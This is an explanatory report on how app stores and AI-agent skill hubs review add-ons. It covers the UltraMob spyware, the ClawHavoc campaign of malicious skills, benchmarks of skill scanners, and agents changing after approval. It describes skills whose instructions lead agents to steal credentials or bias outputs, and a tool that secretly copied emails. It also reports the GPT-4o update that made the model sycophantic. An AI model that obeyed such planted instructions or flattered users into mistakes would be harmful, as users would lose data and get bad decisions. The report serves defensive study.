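Reviewers would not have spotted the malware from its permissions either. Donncha Ó Cearbhaill of Amnesty International, quoted in Freedom of the Press Foundation's *For months, malware stayed on Apple’s App Store*, said there is no very clear line between the data that some legitimate but intrusive apps collect and the data a spyware operator wants. A store that rejected every utility asking for location and microphone access would also reject many legitimate apps.

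The account behind the app belonged to a company called MKV Srls. Osservatorio Nessuno believes that the company's owners probably used it to pass Apple's developer verification, and reports that the company has since been terminated. The researchers call MKV Srls a "disposable publisher identity", as quoted in The Hacker News' *Commercial iPhone Spyware UltraMob Went Undetected on Apple's App Store* (2026). They attribute the spyware itself to another Italian firm, Robco SpA. *Government Malware Was Just Sitting on the Apple App Store for Months* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026) links Robco to government surveillance.

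EDRi's *Inside Italy's low-cost spyware economy* reports that spyware vendors or their buyers routinely use shell and fake companies, sometimes to get their apps into Google Play and make them look legitimate. In the UltraMob case, verification did not keep the developer out, but it did leave a trail, and the researchers connected MKV Srls and Robco through an administrator whom both companies shared with a third firm.

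The researchers had found MySupport from outside the store, while studying a network of websites that imitated the support pages of Italian phone companies and tried to get visitors to install the Android version of the spyware. The Android version was never on Google Play, so its operators had to persuade people to install it by hand, and in at least one case to switch off Android's built-in malware scanner first. iPhone users could download the app from Apple's store.

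Apple removed MySupport on 7 October, after outside researchers had reported it, according to *UltraMob, spyware listed on the App Store for about six months* (2026). The Freedom of the Press Foundation dates the removal to the end of September and credits a report from Amnesty International. The October date fits better with the app's last update, on 30 September. Apple said it removed the app because it contained hidden code that collected user data without disclosing it. Apple's guidelines had prohibited this all along, so its reviewers could have rejected MySupport under the existing rules if they had known about the code.

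The known damage is small. The Hacker News cites an estimate by the analytics company Sensor Tower that people downloaded the app fewer than 5,000 times, and the researchers found no victims. There may still have been some, since the spyware was designed to be inconspicuous. The low numbers also help explain how the app lasted so long, and users for whom MySupport only measured the signal had nothing to report to Apple.

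### The missing denominator

Heer points out that outsiders cannot tell how unusual UltraMob was. They learn only about the malicious apps that somebody finds, but a store's miss rate, the share of malicious submissions it lets through, also depends on the ones nobody has found.

The share of malicious apps that a store misses depends on how many remain undiscovered. Suppose a store rejects 22,000 malicious submissions in a year, and researchers later find 100 malicious apps that it approved. If those 100 are the only ones, the store missed fewer than one in 200. If another 10,000 are still on sale undiscovered, it missed nearly a third. The store's published figures and the news coverage would be the same in both cases.

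Heer also warns, with a half-serious comparison to finding two ants in a kitchen, against assuming that the malicious apps found so far are the only ones. Tsai (2026), in *UltraMob Government Malware in the App Store*, goes further and argues that it is not irresponsible to extrapolate. He reasons that there must be many more "sleepers" unless the people who find these apps are very lucky guessers or have examined a large part of the store.

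He is probably right that there are more, but his argument doesn't give an estimate of how many. Researchers don't pick apps at random. Osservatorio Nessuno found MySupport because its operators also ran a clumsy set of fake websites, and an investigator with a good lead can find the only bad app in a store of two million. But operators who leave fewer traces elsewhere wouldn't have given researchers that lead, so their apps are the most likely to remain.

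Phone data like that used by Kotzias and colleagues is a better basis for an estimate, since it covers everything people installed, not only the cases that made the news. But it still relies on antivirus products to identify malware, and in this study four of them had to flag a file before it counted. Spyware that few people have installed, and that does nothing on most phones, could easily have been counted as harmless.

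A store could better measure its own mistakes by having specialists analyse a random sample of approved apps in depth, or by sending its reviewers test submissions without telling them. The published totals from Apple and Google include no results from either method. Random checks would give a useful estimate of common problems, such as advertising fraud, but would be much less useful for rare ones. If one app in 100,000 were targeted spyware, Apple's store of about 2.2 million apps would contain roughly 22 of them. An inspection of 10,000 random apps would have about a 10% chance of including even one, and the specialists would still have to recognise it.

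Hidden test submissions are better suited to rare threats, because the store knows how many it sent. They can show how often reviewers miss the kinds of concealment the testers thought of, but not how many real attackers use those methods.

### When the warning signs are normal

Store review is best at catching mass, repeated malware and worst at catching rare, targeted behaviour, and the same will probably be true for agents. Because the February 2026 campaign of credential-stealing skills was a mass operation, a store that kept records of known malicious skills would have had many chances to spot it. Closing accounts and searching for copies should work about as well on agent add-ons as on phone apps, as long as the copies resemble one another.

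Targeted behaviour is likely to be harder to detect in an agent than it was in MySupport. A network tester that takes instructions from a distant server, treats users differently, or stays idle for weeks before acting is at least a little odd. The travel agent does all of these things when it is working properly. It gets each step from a model on a server, behaves differently for every user because every inbox is different, and may wait a month for a cheaper fare. It also needs no pretext for reading private messages, since people install it to read their mail.

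A reviewer therefore can't treat such behaviour as suspicious in itself, and has to work out why the agent is doing it. The test account is little help, because it belongs to an invented person with a sample mailbox, whom a spy would have no reason to target.

So approval is more useful to some people than to others. Most users mainly face criminals who want as many victims as possible, and a well-run store removes a good part of that danger. A journalist or an activist may face an attacker targeting only their phone. Such a person would have learned almost nothing from MySupport's 11 approvals.

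## How well automated scanners judge add-ons for agents

Skill hubs are the closest thing to a field test of store review for agents. Anyone can copy a skill's files, so researchers can collect most of a hub and examine it again, which outsiders can't do with everything Apple has approved. Researchers can also rerun some of the hubs' scanners, because the scanners' makers publish the code.

### ClawHavoc

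ClawHub hosts skills for OpenClaw, an AI assistant that people run on their own computers. According to a timeline by Secure Blink, attackers uploaded at least 14 malicious skills between 27 and 29 January 2026 and had published more than 230 on ClawHub and the code-sharing site GitHub by 1 February.

The security company Koi then audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found that 341 were malicious, about one in eight. The Hacker News (2026) reports that 335 of them belonged to a campaign that Koi named ClawHavoc. These skills looked like useful tools, such as cryptocurrency trackers and video summarisers, but required another program, which was malware that steals data from Macs.

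Later counts were higher. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a March figure from Cisco of over 800 malicious skills, roughly 20% of the hub. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports that the security company Antiy counted 1,184. The totals probably differ because attackers kept uploading skills, the hub kept deleting them, and many were near copies of one another.

OpenClaw first responded by letting users report skills. By 9 February it had also added automatic scanning by VirusTotal. The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026) explains that ClawHub compares a digital fingerprint of each skill with those of files already in VirusTotal's database. If nothing matches, ClawHub sends the whole skill to Code Insight, VirusTotal's AI analysis. It automatically approves skills that Code Insight rates benign and flags those rated suspicious. According to TechInformed, the maintainers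 warned that scanning was not a "silver bullet".

In March 2026, *MalSkills* described a search of about 150,000 skills from seven hubs. Manual review confirmed that 400 were malicious. Of these, 262 were previously undisclosed and came from three hubs, including ClawHub, that said they already checked skills for security. The search could not measure how many other malicious skills the hubs' scanners had stopped.

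### How a scanner reads a skill

The simplest scanners apply fixed rules. They look for patterns such as code that reads a password file, and some also flag suspicious combinations, such as access to secrets together with a network connection. Rules take little computation and produce the same result every time, but they detect only what their writers anticipated.

Other scanners combine rules with a language model. In Cisco's skill-scanner, the model can add to the rules' findings but can't remove any. NVIDIA's skillspector has a model review all the findings, including those from the rules, and discard the ones it can't confirm.

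A third design uses an AI agent as the auditor. Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard opens a skill's files, compares the skill's stated function with what it does, and then reviews its own findings. The community tool skill-vetter is itself a skill and contains instructions for a coding agent to inspect other skills.

All three designs have more trouble with written instructions than with code. A script that steals a password has to contain commands a computer can run, and a rule can look for those commands. An instruction to steal the password can be worded in countless ways, and nothing happens until an agent obeys it. Defences against prompt injection don't help much either, because most rely on a boundary between instructions and data that skills lack, as Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé explain in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026).

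Suppose a skill tells the travel agent to read a login token and send it to the railway's server. This is a normal way to sign in to an online service, but the same steps would be theft if the server belonged to someone else. The scanner has to determine whether the action serves the skill's stated purpose, which it can't do by checking for forbidden words.

To test scanners, Guo and colleagues assembled 3,944 malicious skills, most of them written by a language model. They kept a generated skill only if its attack worked in an isolated test environment or the test agent recognised and refused it. AI-Infra-Guard caught 99.2% of the attacks placed in code but only 74.8% of those placed in instructions. For skill-scanner without a language model, the figures were 46.9% and 18.7%. A commercial scanner from Sentry caught 97.6% of the instruction attacks, but it also flagged 937 of 4,000 harmless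 skills.

Instructions matter in real attacks too. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined malicious skills collected from two hubs and found 84.2% of the harmful elements in the main instruction file. But Guo and colleagues found that only 12 of 703 real malicious skills were meant to change the agent's own goals, identity or rules. Most attackers seem to use the instructions to deliver ordinary malware.

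### Six scanners on the same skills

The most thorough comparison so far is by Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*. They tested four scanners that hubs use and two community tools on seven datasets. For scanners that needed a language model, they tried Qwen3.6, DeepSeek-V4 and GPT-5.4.

The paper's abstract gives the number of skills studied as 1,147, which appears to be a mistake. The seven datasets contain 1,477 skills (886 malicious and 591 harmless), and each scanner's results add up to the same total.

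Five of the datasets were synthetic, meaning researchers had written or planted the attacks, and Yang and colleagues kept the original labels. The other two came from real hubs, and the team checked them by hand. Removing duplicates cut Guo and colleagues' 703 malicious skills to 193, and the team confirmed 148 of those. They accepted only 95 of the 157 skills that Liu and colleagues had called malicious. They reclassified the others as benign, risky (potentially harmful but with legitimate intent) or suspicious (with unclear intent), and left the risky and suspicious ones out of the test.

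The table shows each scanner with the model that gave it the best overall score, plus skill-scanner's result with rules alone.

| Scanner | Used by | Design | Malicious skills missed | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's own engine | ClawHub | Rules | 92.6% | 0% |
| skillscan-security | Community | Rules | 14.9% | 50.4% |
| skill-scanner | SkillMD | Rules | 63.9% | 12.0% |
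| skill-scanner | SkillMD | Rules and Qwen3.6 | 4.9% | 17.8% |
| skillspector | ClawHub, SkillMD | Rules and GPT-5.4 | 5.8% | 22.2% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | ClawHub | Agent with GPT-5.4 | 13.9% | 8.5% |
| skill-vetter | Community | Agent with Qwen3.6 | 7.0% | 6.3% |

The best scanner used by a hub, skill-scanner with Qwen3.6, missed 4.9% of the malicious skills and flagged 17.8% of the harmless ones. The community tool skill-vetter missed slightly more, 7.0%, but flagged only 6.3% of the harmless skills. Without a language model, skill-scanner missed nearly two-thirds of the malicious skills. ClawHub's own engine, which it runs alongside other scanners, flagged no harmless skills but caught only 66 of the 886 malicious ones.

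These results depend heavily on the model the scanner uses. AI-Infra-Guard caught 72.6% of the real malicious skills from Liu and colleagues' collection with Qwen3.6 and 9.5% with DeepSeek-V4. Even with the same model, its verdict changed between three runs for 64.3% of the skills in that dataset. A listing that names only the scanner therefore omits much of what a user needs to judge the result.

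### Why scanners get it wrong

Yang and colleagues classified 2,790 findings that had led scanners to flag harmless skills. The largest group, 36%, involved access to credentials or to data on the user's machine. One scanner blocked clawcall, a skill that makes phone calls for its user, because the skill sent its API key (a password for software) to the ClawCall service, which had issued the key.

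Another 19% concerned code that an attacker might exploit, but in most of these cases the scanner had misread the code or the code used only local inputs. In 12%, a skill's behaviour did not seem to match its description. Another 10% involved commands that only sounded like prompt injection, such as an instruction to move on to phase 3 of a task without asking the user. Software installation made up 9%. In 6%, a scanner couldn't inspect everything and treated the gap as evidence of malice.

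Scanners that used only rules missed malicious skills for different reasons than scanners that used language models. About 83% of the rule-only scanners' misses occurred because no rule matched the attack. In 64% to 90% of the misses by language-model scanners, depending on the scanner, the scanner found the malicious content but failed to block it. Some rated the problem as too minor, while others classified it as harmless or outside their scope. For example, AI-Infra-Guard detected a skill that told the agent to bias company valuations, but classified this as a compliance issue rather than a security threat.

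Making scanners stricter would not necessarily help. One warning about undeclared network access appeared for 48.3% of malicious skills but also for 29.3% of harmless ones, so a hub that blocked every skill with that warning would reject many harmless skills.

Better instructions for the scanner can reduce both false alarms and misses. Yang and colleagues rewrote part of skill-vetter's instructions and tested the new version with GPT-5.4 on 300 skills they had not used before. False alarms fell from an average of 66 to 9 among the 150 harmless skills, and misses fell from 11 to 6 among the 150 malicious ones. The improvement was smaller with the other models, and in one of nine settings the overall score got worse.

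### Malicious, vulnerable or suspicious

Estimates of how many skills are dangerous range from about one in a thousand to nearly half, largely because studies count different things.

Liu and colleagues used a demanding test to identify malicious skills, meaning those whose authors intend to harm the user. They searched 98,380 skills for suspicious patterns, ran the 4,287 matches in isolated environments containing fake passwords, and had two researchers review the 762 that did something suspicious. They confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the total. More than half of these appeared to come from a single attacker.

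A vulnerable skill may be written in good faith but still leave its user open to attack. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026, *Technical Report*) scanned 3,984 skills for the security company Snyk and found critical issues in 13.4%. Snyk's critical category covers signs of prompt injection, malicious code and suspicious downloads, so it includes some clear attacks. The researchers confirmed malicious content in only 76 skills (1.9%), but they hadn't had time to check every flag.

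Snyk's milder warnings are even less of an accusation. Snyk gave one of them to 17.7% of ClawHub skills because they fetch outside content, which could contain a prompt injection. The travel agent's skill would get this warning for reading fare pages, and another if it could pay for a ticket.

A suspicious skill is one that a scanner flagged. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the hubs' own scans flagged 46.8% of skills on ClawHub, 23% on Skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory. Yang and colleagues found that skillspector advised against installing 45.8% of the ClawHub skills it had audited. More than 90% of popular ClawHub skills failed the stricter standard set in *SkillProbe* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

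| Source | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Confirmed malicious behaviour, two hubs | 0.16% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | Confirmed malicious content, mostly ClawHub | 1.9% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | At least one critical issue | 13.4% |
| Holzbauer and colleagues | Flagged by the hub's scanners | 6% to 46.8% |
| Yang and colleagues | skillspector's advice not to install, ClawHub | 45.8% |

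Different scanners often disagree about which skills to flag, so their flags don't measure malice well. Holzbauer and colleagues compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from Skills.sh. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of them, but all five agreed on only 33.

The same team then examined the GitHub projects behind skills that two scanners had flagged, to see whether that context could explain the warnings. Only 15 of 2,887 cases (0.52%) still looked suspicious. Many of the others behaved as expected given the rest of the project.

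This supports the view that most flags are false alarms, but the sample contained only flagged skills, so it doesn't show that 0.52% of all skills are malicious. The sample also left out ClawHub, where the best-known campaign took place, because skills there lack a linked GitHub project. Two reviewers checked 18 projects by hand and judged them all benign. This is reassuring, but a sample that small could easily include no malicious projects even if one in ten were malicious.

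### What a flag is worth

How often a scanner's flags are right depends on both its error rates and the base rate, the share of all skills that are malicious.

Suppose a hub has 100,000 skills and 160 are malicious, which matches Liu and colleagues' rate of 0.16%. At the error rates in Yang and colleagues' test, skill-vetter would catch about 149 of the malicious skills and miss 11. It would also flag 6.3% of the 99,840 harmless skills, or about 6,290. Only 149 of its roughly 6,440 flags, about 1 in 43, would be correct.

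Skill-scanner, the best tool used by a hub, would catch 152 malicious skills and flag about 17,770 harmless ones, so about 1 in 118 flagged skills would be malicious.

Harmless skills outnumber harmful ones by so much that flagging even a small share of them produces thousands of false alarms. For half of skill-vetter's flags to be right, it could flag only about 0.15% of harmless skills, a rate about 42 times lower than in the test.

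Skill-vetter's flags would have been right far more often during ClawHavoc, when Koi audited ClawHub and found that 341 of its 2,857 skills were malicious. At the same error rates, the scanner would have caught about 317 of them and raised about 159 false alarms, so about two in three flags would have been correct. Etteib and colleagues later searched ClawHub and confirmed 48 malicious skills among 30,228, again about 0.16%. Their method differed from Koi's and was cautious enough to miss many attacks, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the share of malicious skills had fallen a great deal.

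The 0.16% base rate is a minimum, because Liu and colleagues ran only skills that matched their patterns, for at most 60 seconds per run. When they rechecked a tenth of the matches that had not made it through testing, 1.9% were attacks they had missed. Another 93.2% contained triggers that had not fired within the time limit, and what those would have done is unclear. But if Yang and colleagues were right to accept only 95 of the 157, the confirmed base rate drops to about 0.1%, and only about 1 in 71 of skill-vetter's flags would be correct.

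Error rates measured in a test may not carry over to a live hub either. Yang and colleagues also tried skill-vetter on SkillSafetyBench, a dataset outside their main test. With Qwen3.6, it missed an average of 109 of 154 malicious skills (71%), compared with 7.0% in the main test. False alarm rates can change too. Skillspector never flagged more than 22.2% of harmless skills in the main test, but it advised against 45.8% of skills on ClawHub, and nobody has found evidence that close to half of the skills there are malicious.

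VirusTotal's results show how a narrow test can mislead. In Guo and colleagues' study, VirusTotal caught 87.9% of the real malicious skills but only 21.6% of the full set. Two accounts had published 81% of the real ones, and most of these delivered conventional malware, which VirusTotal recognises well. It caught 9.1% of the real skills that stole credentials directly.

For someone deciding whether to install a skill, the miss rate matters most. In the example, a skill picked at random has a 1 in 625 chance of being malicious. If skill-vetter misses 7.0% of malicious skills, a skill that passes has about a 1 in 8,400 chance. If it misses 71%, as on SkillSafetyBench, the chance is about 1 in 870, so passing the scan only slightly lowers the risk. In either case, the result applies only to the version that was scanned.

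### Who checks the flags

If only 1 flag in 43 is right, a hub that deletes every flagged skill will mostly delete the work of honest developers. If it displays the warnings instead, users will see so many that they learn to ignore them. People therefore have to review the flags, and scanners differ mainly in how much review work they create.

Reviewing skill-vetter's 6,440 flags at ten minutes each would take about 1,070 hours, and reviewing skill-scanner's would take nearly 3,000. A hub would have to clear that backlog only once, but it would also have to review new skills. Guo and colleagues report that major platforms were receiving over 500 submissions a day. At skill-vetter's rate, 500 submissions would produce about 32 flags, which would take a more manageable five hours a day to review. If a scanner flagged 45.8% of submissions, review would take 38 hours a day.

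Beurer-Kellner and colleagues say that reviewing every skill by hand is infeasible, and recommend that hubs block skills with critical findings until someone has checked them. On these figures, that is practical if the scanner flags few skills. The scanning itself costs little. Yang and colleagues estimate that skill-vetter costs about a tenth of a cent per skill with Qwen3.6, but about 50 cents with GPT-5.4.

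A hub can also filter skills before people review them. In Liu and colleagues' procedure, confirmed attacks made up 0.16% of all skills, 3.7% of those that matched a suspicious pattern, and 21% of those that also misbehaved when run. Human reviewers read only the last group, so about one in five of the skills they read was malicious. However, each stage misses some attacks.

Etteib and colleagues instead set their scanner to flag only the clearest cases. It flagged 359 of 134,934 skills, and two reviewers with security experience read all 359. They judged 131 to be malicious, 80 to be offensive security tools that might have legitimate uses, and 27 to be false alarms. They could not agree on the other 121. The paper reports that 83% of the flags were right, but that figure excludes the security tools and the disputed skills. The reviewers confirmed 36% of all flags as malicious. At this strict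 setting, the scanner had caught only 11 of 21 malicious skills in the laboratory.

The 121 disputed skills made up a third of the flags, so even careful human review often fails to settle whether a skill is malicious. A hub still has to decide whether to list those skills, so it needs a rule for them. Reviewers also can't correct scanner misses they never see, and ClawHub's February procedure automatically approved skills after a benign verdict. Random spot checks would seldom find the malicious skills a scanner missed, just as they would seldom find rare spyware in Apple's store.

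## What can change after approval

A store's approval covers the version its reviewers examined. This works fairly well for an ordinary app, since the program on people's phones mostly stays the same until the developer submits another version. An agent, however, can start behaving differently overnight without a new submission.

### Six moving parts

After a store approves the travel agent, the developer may switch it to a newer language model. If the model runs on a server, Apple gets no notice of the switch. In the ChatGPT directory, OpenAI supplies the model, so OpenAI makes the change, and it affects many plugins at once. Apple will be in a similar position once Siri can act inside other companies' apps, since Apple provides the model. Developers will also be able to write skills that combine several actions, according to Apple's *Siri AI is now open to all developers*, and Apple will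 give details of the terms and usage policies later.

The developer may also have rewritten the agent's instructions, which can matter as much as new code. For instance, Yang and colleagues removed most of skill-vetter's false alarms by rewording part of its instructions, without changing the model.

The seat-reservation tool runs on the developer's server, where its code may have changed several times since approval. The emails and fare pages that the agent reads change constantly. The developer may have sold the business. The agent may also write small programs as it works, such as one to sort 200 fares by price and arrival time, and these did not exist when the reviewers examined the app.

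| What changes | Is the store told? | Could the store detect it? | Does the store forbid it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Apple: not if it runs on a server. OpenAI makes the change itself | By repeating old tests and comparing the results | No |
| Instructions | Apple: only those inside the app. OpenAI: yes, for skills and the server's instructions to the model | Yes, if the store holds the text; otherwise only from the agent's behaviour | Only if they hide a feature or break another rule |
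| A remote tool's behaviour | Apple: no. OpenAI: only if the tool's definition changes | Through tests, complaints or outside research | Hidden side effects, yes; ordinary changes, no |
| Content the agent reads | No | Hardly, since it differs for every user | No; most of the people who write it have no agreement with the store |
| Owner | Not necessarily; a buyer can take over a company along with its account | Not easily | No general ban, but misrepresentation breaks the rules |
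| Code the agent writes while running | No | Reviewers can see that an agent writes code, but not what it will write later | Apple: yes, if the code changes what apps do. OpenAI: tools may not run operations it had no chance to review |

The stores mostly forbid bad results, such as a hidden feature, and leave developers free to make changes. This is sensible because most changes are improvements, but a store can't tell that a developer has broken a rule until it notices the result.

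### New code on the phone

Apple's main rule against altering an app after review is guideline 2.5.2. Apple requires apps to be "self-contained in their bundles", meaning their packages, and forbids them to "download, install, or execute code which introduces or changes features or functionality". The ban includes code that changes other apps, and it also applies to iPhone apps distributed through other marketplaces in the EU and Japan.

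As an exception, educational apps that teach programming may download code if the user can view and edit all of it and the app doesn't use it for anything else. Apple's broader rule for the Mac App Store covers "resources" as well as code, and forbids downloads that "significantly change the app from what we see during the review process". A file of new instructions for an agent could plausibly count as a resource, so the Mac rule may cover some changes that the iPhone rule doesn't.

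Apple applied the iPhone rule in March 2026 when it blocked updates to AI coding apps, as MacRumors reported. These were updates, so Apple had already approved an earlier version of each app. Strict enforcement can also delay security fixes, because developers can't release them in an update while their updates are blocked.

Most changes to the travel agent would fall outside 2.5.2. If the developer changes the model or its instructions on the server, the phone still receives text, which the app displays or acts on using functions it already had. A program that the agent writes and runs on the phone would break the rule if it changed what the app does, but running the same program on the developer's server apparently would not. This gives developers a reason to run generated code on servers, which protects the phone but leaves Apple with even less to examine.

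### Apple's ban on bait-and-switch apps

On 16 October 2026, Apple added guideline 2.5.19. In its announcement, Apple describes the rule as clarifying a longstanding ban on apps misrepresenting themselves during review "and then changing after approval". Its example is an app that gains functions missing from the submitted version. Developers who do this risk losing the app and their membership of Apple's developer programme.

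According to すまほん!!'s *審査後に「変身」する悪質アプリ、ついにアップルが強硬策* (2026), a Japanese news report, Apple's rule 2.5.19 prohibits hidden, dormant or undocumented features and requires an app's functions to be clear to both users and reviewers. The report adds that trying to hide undocumented features in the compiled program, for example by making the code hard to read, is grounds for removing the app and closing the developer's account.

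Apple's summary is thus about what an app does later, while the new rule is mainly about what a developer puts into the app. Both cover a submitted app with a switched-off function that comes on after approval. The rule fits less well when the function was never in the app. Suppose the travel agent's developer changes the instructions on the server so that the agent favours hotels that pay a commission. If the developer planned this all along, it matches Apple's summary, but the rule doesn't describe it very clearly because the compiled program contains nothing hidden. Apple could still act, because it holds developers responsible for software outside the package and bans misleading apps generally.

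Rijo (2026) also notes the differences in wording in *Apple's App Store rules now require apps to remove AI intimate imagery*, and concludes that the update restates the rules in sharper language and, in places, with stated penalties. Apple's list of changes says that guideline 2.3.1 used to cover this policy. The older text already banned hidden features in almost the same words. Rijo adds that Apple gave no effective date and published no marked-up comparison of the old and new rules.

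Developers must describe changes in the notes that accompany a submission. A change made entirely on a server involves no submission, so there are no notes in which to describe it.

A breach of 2.5.19 would therefore usually be discovered after it had reached users, perhaps through a user's complaint, a researcher's examination of the app or another test by Apple. Tsai (2026), in *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts*, argues that Apple's reviewers cannot defend against bait-and-switch at all and "can only police deceptive behavior after the fact". Recent experience mostly supports this view. According to Mendes (2026), in *Apple’s new App Store rules crack down on AI nudification*, outsiders exposed the "nudify" apps that preceded the new rule, and one of them, the Tech Transparency Project, found dozens in January. Outsiders also found UltraMob.

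Tsai's claim is a little too strong, since Apple can reject an app if reviewers find a dormant function in the package, and it probably sometimes does. But Apple removed about 160 bait-and-switch apps a day in 2025, all of which had passed review.

In its October announcement, Apple instead cites "over 150K apps with safety issues" that it kept from customers in the previous year. This figure closely matches the number of rejections under the guidelines' safety chapter. If it comes from those rejections, it counts submissions that Apple blocked before release and does not measure Apple's ability to catch later changes.

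Vague rules about change can also hurt honest developers. Phillip Shoemaker, a former head of App Review, writes in a post quoted by Tsai that he kept the guidelines "gray on purpose" so that reviewers could judge new kinds of apps. He now criticises Apple for sending a developer a termination letter that named no app, version or date. A developer might change an agent's instructions every week, and would want to know which changes Apple regards as deceptive.

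### What OpenAI checks again

OpenAI has more detailed rules than Apple on changes after approval, partly because it can contact a plugin's server and read its list of tools. It compares each tool's description, inputs and labels with the published versions. OpenAI sorts changes roughly as follows.

| Change to an approved plugin | Check | When users get it |
|---|---|---|
| Skills, or information in the submission form | Full review of a new version | After approval, when the developer publishes it |
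| New tool | Automated | After it passes |
| New description, inputs or labels for a tool | Automated | After it passes; the old definition stays in use until then |
| Deleted tool | None | The tool disappears as soon as a scan notices |
| The server's instructions to the model | Automated, together with the affected tools | After the checks finish without finding problems |
| Content of the plugin's screens, at the same address | None, if it stays compatible | On release, though ChatGPT may show an old copy for up to an hour |
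| Server code, or the data a tool returns | None, if the tool still fits its definition | Immediately |
| The server's domain | Review as a new plugin | After approval and publication |

Suppose the travel agent's developer adds a tool for cancelling seats, lets the mail search look inside attachments, and deletes a tool for setting reminders. The reminder tool disappears at the next scan. If the cancellation tool passes and the search change doesn't, users can cancel seats but keep the old search. OpenAI also says that an incomplete check does not count as approval, even if it found nothing wrong. That is a good rule, because otherwise a change could go live after a check that broke down halfway.

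Deleting a tool without review is usually safe, because it takes an ability away from the agent. But if the developer deleted the cancellation tool, the agent could still book seats and could no longer cancel a seat it booked by mistake.

The larger gap is in the row on server code. OpenAI stores a description of what a tool is supposed to do but lets the developer change how the server does it. The mail search could start keeping a copy of every message it finds without any change to its name, description or inputs. OpenAI forbids such hidden side effects, but comparing definitions would not reveal them. OpenAI acknowledges this limit, telling developers that server changes "take effect before a scan can discover or approve them".

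Embedded pages pose the same problem. A plugin can display pages from its developer's own website, including complete editing tools, and the developer can change the contents later. Such pages can require extra review at the start. OpenAI also investigates plugins that users report as harmful or misleading, so it doesn't depend on scans alone. But users have to notice a problem before they can report it, and a plugin that secretly copies an email leaves no sign of this in the conversation.

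### Trusted, then updated

In December 2025 the security company Koi described a group it called ShadyPanda, which had published extensions for Chrome and Edge. A browser extension is a small program that adds a function to a browser, and the browser normally updates it automatically. Koi linked the group to extensions with about 4.3 million users in total.

Five of these extensions, with about 300,000 users, had worked as legitimate programs, in some cases for years, before updates in mid-2024 made them malicious. Google had given one of them its "featured" and "verified" badges. The listings kept their user counts, ratings and badges when the code changed, so someone who looked at them in late 2024 would have seen a reputation that earlier versions had earned. Koi published its findings roughly a year and a half after the updates.

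Koi also found the best-known case involving a tool for agents. In September 2025, it reported that an MCP server called postmark-mcp, which let agents send email, had begun secretly copying every message to an outside address. The server imitated a product from the email company Postmark. Koi found 15 harmless versions before the malicious one and estimated that the server was downloaded about 1,500 times a week. Koi published its report about eight days after the malicious version appeared.

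Download counts overstate the number of people affected, because automated systems often download the same package repeatedly. The tool was published on npm, a public code registry that does not review packages before listing them, so no store had approved it. It is still a useful test case for store review, because a reviewer who examined any of the first 15 versions would have been right to approve it.

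Eight days is much faster than a year and a half, probably in part because anyone could download the old and new versions of postmark-mcp and compare them. Outsiders can't do this with an MCP server that runs remotely, as those in the ChatGPT directory do, because the code never leaves the developer's machines. If the same change had happened on a remote server, researchers would have had to infer it from where the emails went, which might have taken longer than eight days.

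### Changes nobody intended

An agent can also change when everyone involved is honest. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update within days because the model had become too eager to flatter and agree with people. OpenAI had not intended this, and its pre-release tests had looked good. In a chatbot, the result was mostly bad advice. The same tendency could lead the travel agent to accept the wrong conference dates from a user and buy the ticket, where the previous model would have pointed out the mistake.

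OpenAI's episode shows that such changes happen, but not how much they affect an agent. The scanner tests measured that effect in one agent, AI-Infra-Guard. Switching its model from Qwen3.6 to DeepSeek-V4 cut the share of malicious skills it caught in one set from nearly three-quarters to under a tenth.

Those models come from different companies, so the gap is probably larger than most upgrades would cause. The swap was also the researchers' choice, not a developer's. But developers do change suppliers, often to save money, and under the stores' current rules a developer that runs a model on its own server could make a similar swap without telling anyone. A swap could as easily make an agent safer. A newer model may be better at ignoring hostile text in an email, and keeping the approved model would then leave users less safe.

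OpenAI's list of changes that trigger a new check includes only changes by the developer. It omits OpenAI's own model upgrades, although an upgrade could change how every approved plugin behaves. OpenAI may well test popular plugins before releasing a model, but it doesn't promise this in its published rules for developers.

### The price of standing still

The simplest remedy is to pin the version, so that users keep the one reviewers saw until they choose a newer one. This would have protected people who already had a harmless version of postmark-mcp or one of the ShadyPanda extensions, but it would also have kept them on versions with known security flaws. Pinning the model is harder because model companies retire old versions, and pinning the content an agent reads would defeat the purpose of having an agent.

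Delaying updates is a milder form of the same remedy. If users had waited 14 days before installing each new version of postmark-mcp, most would have avoided the malicious one, because Koi reported it after about eight days. The same delay would have done nothing against ShadyPanda, which went unreported for about 18 months. It would also have held back every security fix by two weeks. That may be reasonable for a new feature, but not for a fix to a flaw that lets strangers read people's mail.

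Signing tool descriptions is a less burdensome safeguard. The developer or the store attaches a digital signature to a tool's definition, and the agent refuses to use the tool if the text no longer matches. This stops a third party from tampering with the description and shows when an approved definition has changed. Most security fixes don't change the description, so signing barely slows them down. But because the signature covers only the description, it doesn't protect against changes to the server's code. A tool described as sending email could also copy each message to a stranger and still have a valid signature.

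Reviewing every change would catch more problems if the store could see the code. Apple takes an average of 14 hours to review minor updates, which would be tolerable for most fixes. OpenAI tells developers whose server changes break a plugin to undo them rather than wait for a review, so it evidently doesn't expect reviews to be quick enough for emergencies.

If 10,000 plugins each changed their server code once a day, a ten-minute check of every change would take nearly 1,700 hours a day, or more than 200 people working eight hours each. Stores could offer faster review for security fixes, but that would give attackers a good reason to label their updates as security fixes.

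With continuous re-testing, the store allows changes without delay and regularly repeats its tests on the live product. This can reveal a new model or new server code that nobody reported. But it finds problems only after users have been exposed to them, and agents vary from one run to the next even when nothing has changed, as AI-Infra-Guard's verdicts did.

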